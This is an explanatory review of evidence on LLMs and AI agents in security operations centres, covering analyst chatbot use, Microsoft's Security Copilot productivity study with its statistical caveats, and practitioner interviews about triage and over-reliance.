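The time saved depended heavily on which method the researchers used first. When they worked by hand first, they averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and then 6.9 with the agent. When they used the agent first, they averaged 10.0 minutes with it and then 10.4 by hand. The second attempt is easier because the person already knows the case. Comparing only first attempts gives 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a 37% reduction. That is in line with the analysts' estimates, but it comes from only four tickets in each condition,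 handled by people who had built the agent.

### What analysts asked a chatbot

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks. More than half were tier-1 analysts, and all had volunteered.

The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical evidence and improving their writing. According to Thurner and colleagues' summary of the study, 31% of the questions were about what a command does. Most conversations lasted one to three exchanges. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of a case and kept important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, says the analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own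 decisions.

GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It couldn't investigate an alert, so asking it for a verdict would often have been pointless. The study is good evidence of how analysts used a chatbot with these limits, but weaker evidence that analysts would refuse a verdict from an agent that had searched the logs.

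Analysts averaged about 69 questions each over ten months, or roughly seven a month, but a few heavy users asked a large share of the total. Use grew over the period, mostly because of a subset of analysts.

### Speed in live operations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compares 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar organisations that did not. It uses records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. An incident is a group of related alerts that analysts investigate together. All three researchers work for Microsoft.

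Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among the others over the same period. If *T* is the typical time adopters take to resolve an incident and *C* is the time for the comparison group, then

$$\text{reduction} \approx 1-\frac{T_{\text{after}}/T_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{after}}/C_{\text{before}}}$$

This removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a wave of harder attacks. The researchers also adjusted for features of the incidents and the organisations.

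| Time since adoption | Estimated reduction in resolution time | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | −3.0% (slightly slower) | 0.819 |
| Second month | 12.9% | 0.396 |
| Third month onwards | 30.1% | 0.049 |

Adopters averaged 58 minutes per incident before using Copilot, so a 30% reduction would bring the average down to about 40 minutes. But the estimate is very uncertain. Based on a rough calculation from the paper's standard error, the data are consistent with reductions from less than 1% to about 51%. Other versions of the analysis gave reductions of 23% to 34%, and some of these estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

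The study also can't show that Copilot caused the change. An SOC might buy Copilot in the same month that it gets a bigger budget, hires analysts and installs other software. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the organisations willing to pay for Copilot are probably those that benefit most. In a brochure, Microsoft simplifies the result, writing that organisations using Copilot "report" a 30% reduction, although the figure comes from Microsoft's own analysis of their data.

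Resolving incidents faster is useful only if analysts still resolve them correctly. The average resolution time also falls when an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack after five minutes. The study counts only incidents resolved within 12 hours of being opened, which may leave out many of the most serious ones.

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a second Microsoft study, includes how often analysts have to reopen an incident, a measure closer to correctness. Organisations using generative AI tools reopened fewer incidents, though the researchers again could not establish the cause. A low reopening rate is encouraging, but analysts reopen a wrongly dismissed attack only if someone notices the mistake.

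### What practitioners say

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers or heads of security, and three tested defences by simulating attacks. All had used LLMs. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from actual use or was an expectation, and the two often differed.

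Participants had their best experiences with language tasks. Almost all found LLMs helpful for summarising reports about new threats. One engineer's SOC was testing automatic text generation for incident reports at the time of the interview and later put it into regular use. Another SOC used an LLM to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter, and the results pleasantly surprised the analyst there.

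Experience with triage was mixed. One analyst who tried it found the model too generic for his customers' systems. A SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, since both involve large encrypted transfers at night. But the head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated part of the response to impossible-travel alerts, a task similar to the sign-in example.

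Most participants rejected LLMs for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Many based this view on general-purpose chatbots that had no information about their organisation, and much of it was expectation rather than experience. Their objections may apply less to an agent that can search the SOC's own records. Some interviews took place more than a year before others, so participants were not all judging the same generation of models.

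Participants worried most about over-reliance. A few admitted they didn't always check an LLM's output. One manager predicted that analysts would skip a review once because it was easier, then skip it again, until the LLM was making decisions without anybody noticing. Participants attributed over-reliance to time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and the model's ability to explain wrong answers coherently.

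Many participants hoped that reasons and sources would help them catch mistakes. Others doubted it, including an engineer who had seen an LLM argue well for a wrong conclusion. Experiments on explanation format have not settled whether they help. The other safeguards participants proposed were also mostly plans. Almost all participants suggested having the model look up relevant documents before answering, but only one had done this.

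These interviews record perceptions, and people who volunteer to discuss LLMs may be unusually interested in them. Other research has reached similar findings, though. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines security practitioners' discussions on Reddit. According to Banstola and colleagues, that study and a separate set of 28 interviews found substantial use of LLMs alongside concerns about reliability and leaked data.

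### Where the tickets and the interviews differ

The field records and interviews agree most clearly on the importance of local knowledge. The manager whose model flagged backups as theft and the analysts who closed the tunnel alerts were correcting the same kind of error, in which normal activity looked suspicious to anyone who didn't know what was normal there.

The interviews and field records agree less on how cautious an agent should be. Most of the practitioners wanted LLMs to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The university's agent did roughly this. It gave uncertain verdicts on 40 of 108 tickets, and analysts closed most of those 40 as benign. If warnings are nearly always unnecessary, analysts may start deleting them by habit and could delete one that matters. The approach most practitioners wanted therefore depends on analysts continuing to review warnings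 carefully, which the practitioners feared they would stop doing.

Analysts also may not use what they ask for. One of the university analysts said they would need to see how the agent reached its conclusion to trust it more, but the interface already displayed every reasoning step and tool result. The paper doesn't report how often analysts read these, but use rose most after the researchers added screenshots, which show the evidence rather than the reasoning.

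The tickets provide the least evidence about the error that practitioners fear most. Near the end of the study, analyst A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", the researchers' name for the agent. The agent may have earned A2's trust, or A2 may have been starting to form the habit the manager predicted. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to rework some tickets. The 38 tickets that both the agent and the analyst called benign would be a good place to start, as long as the new analysts don't see the drafts.
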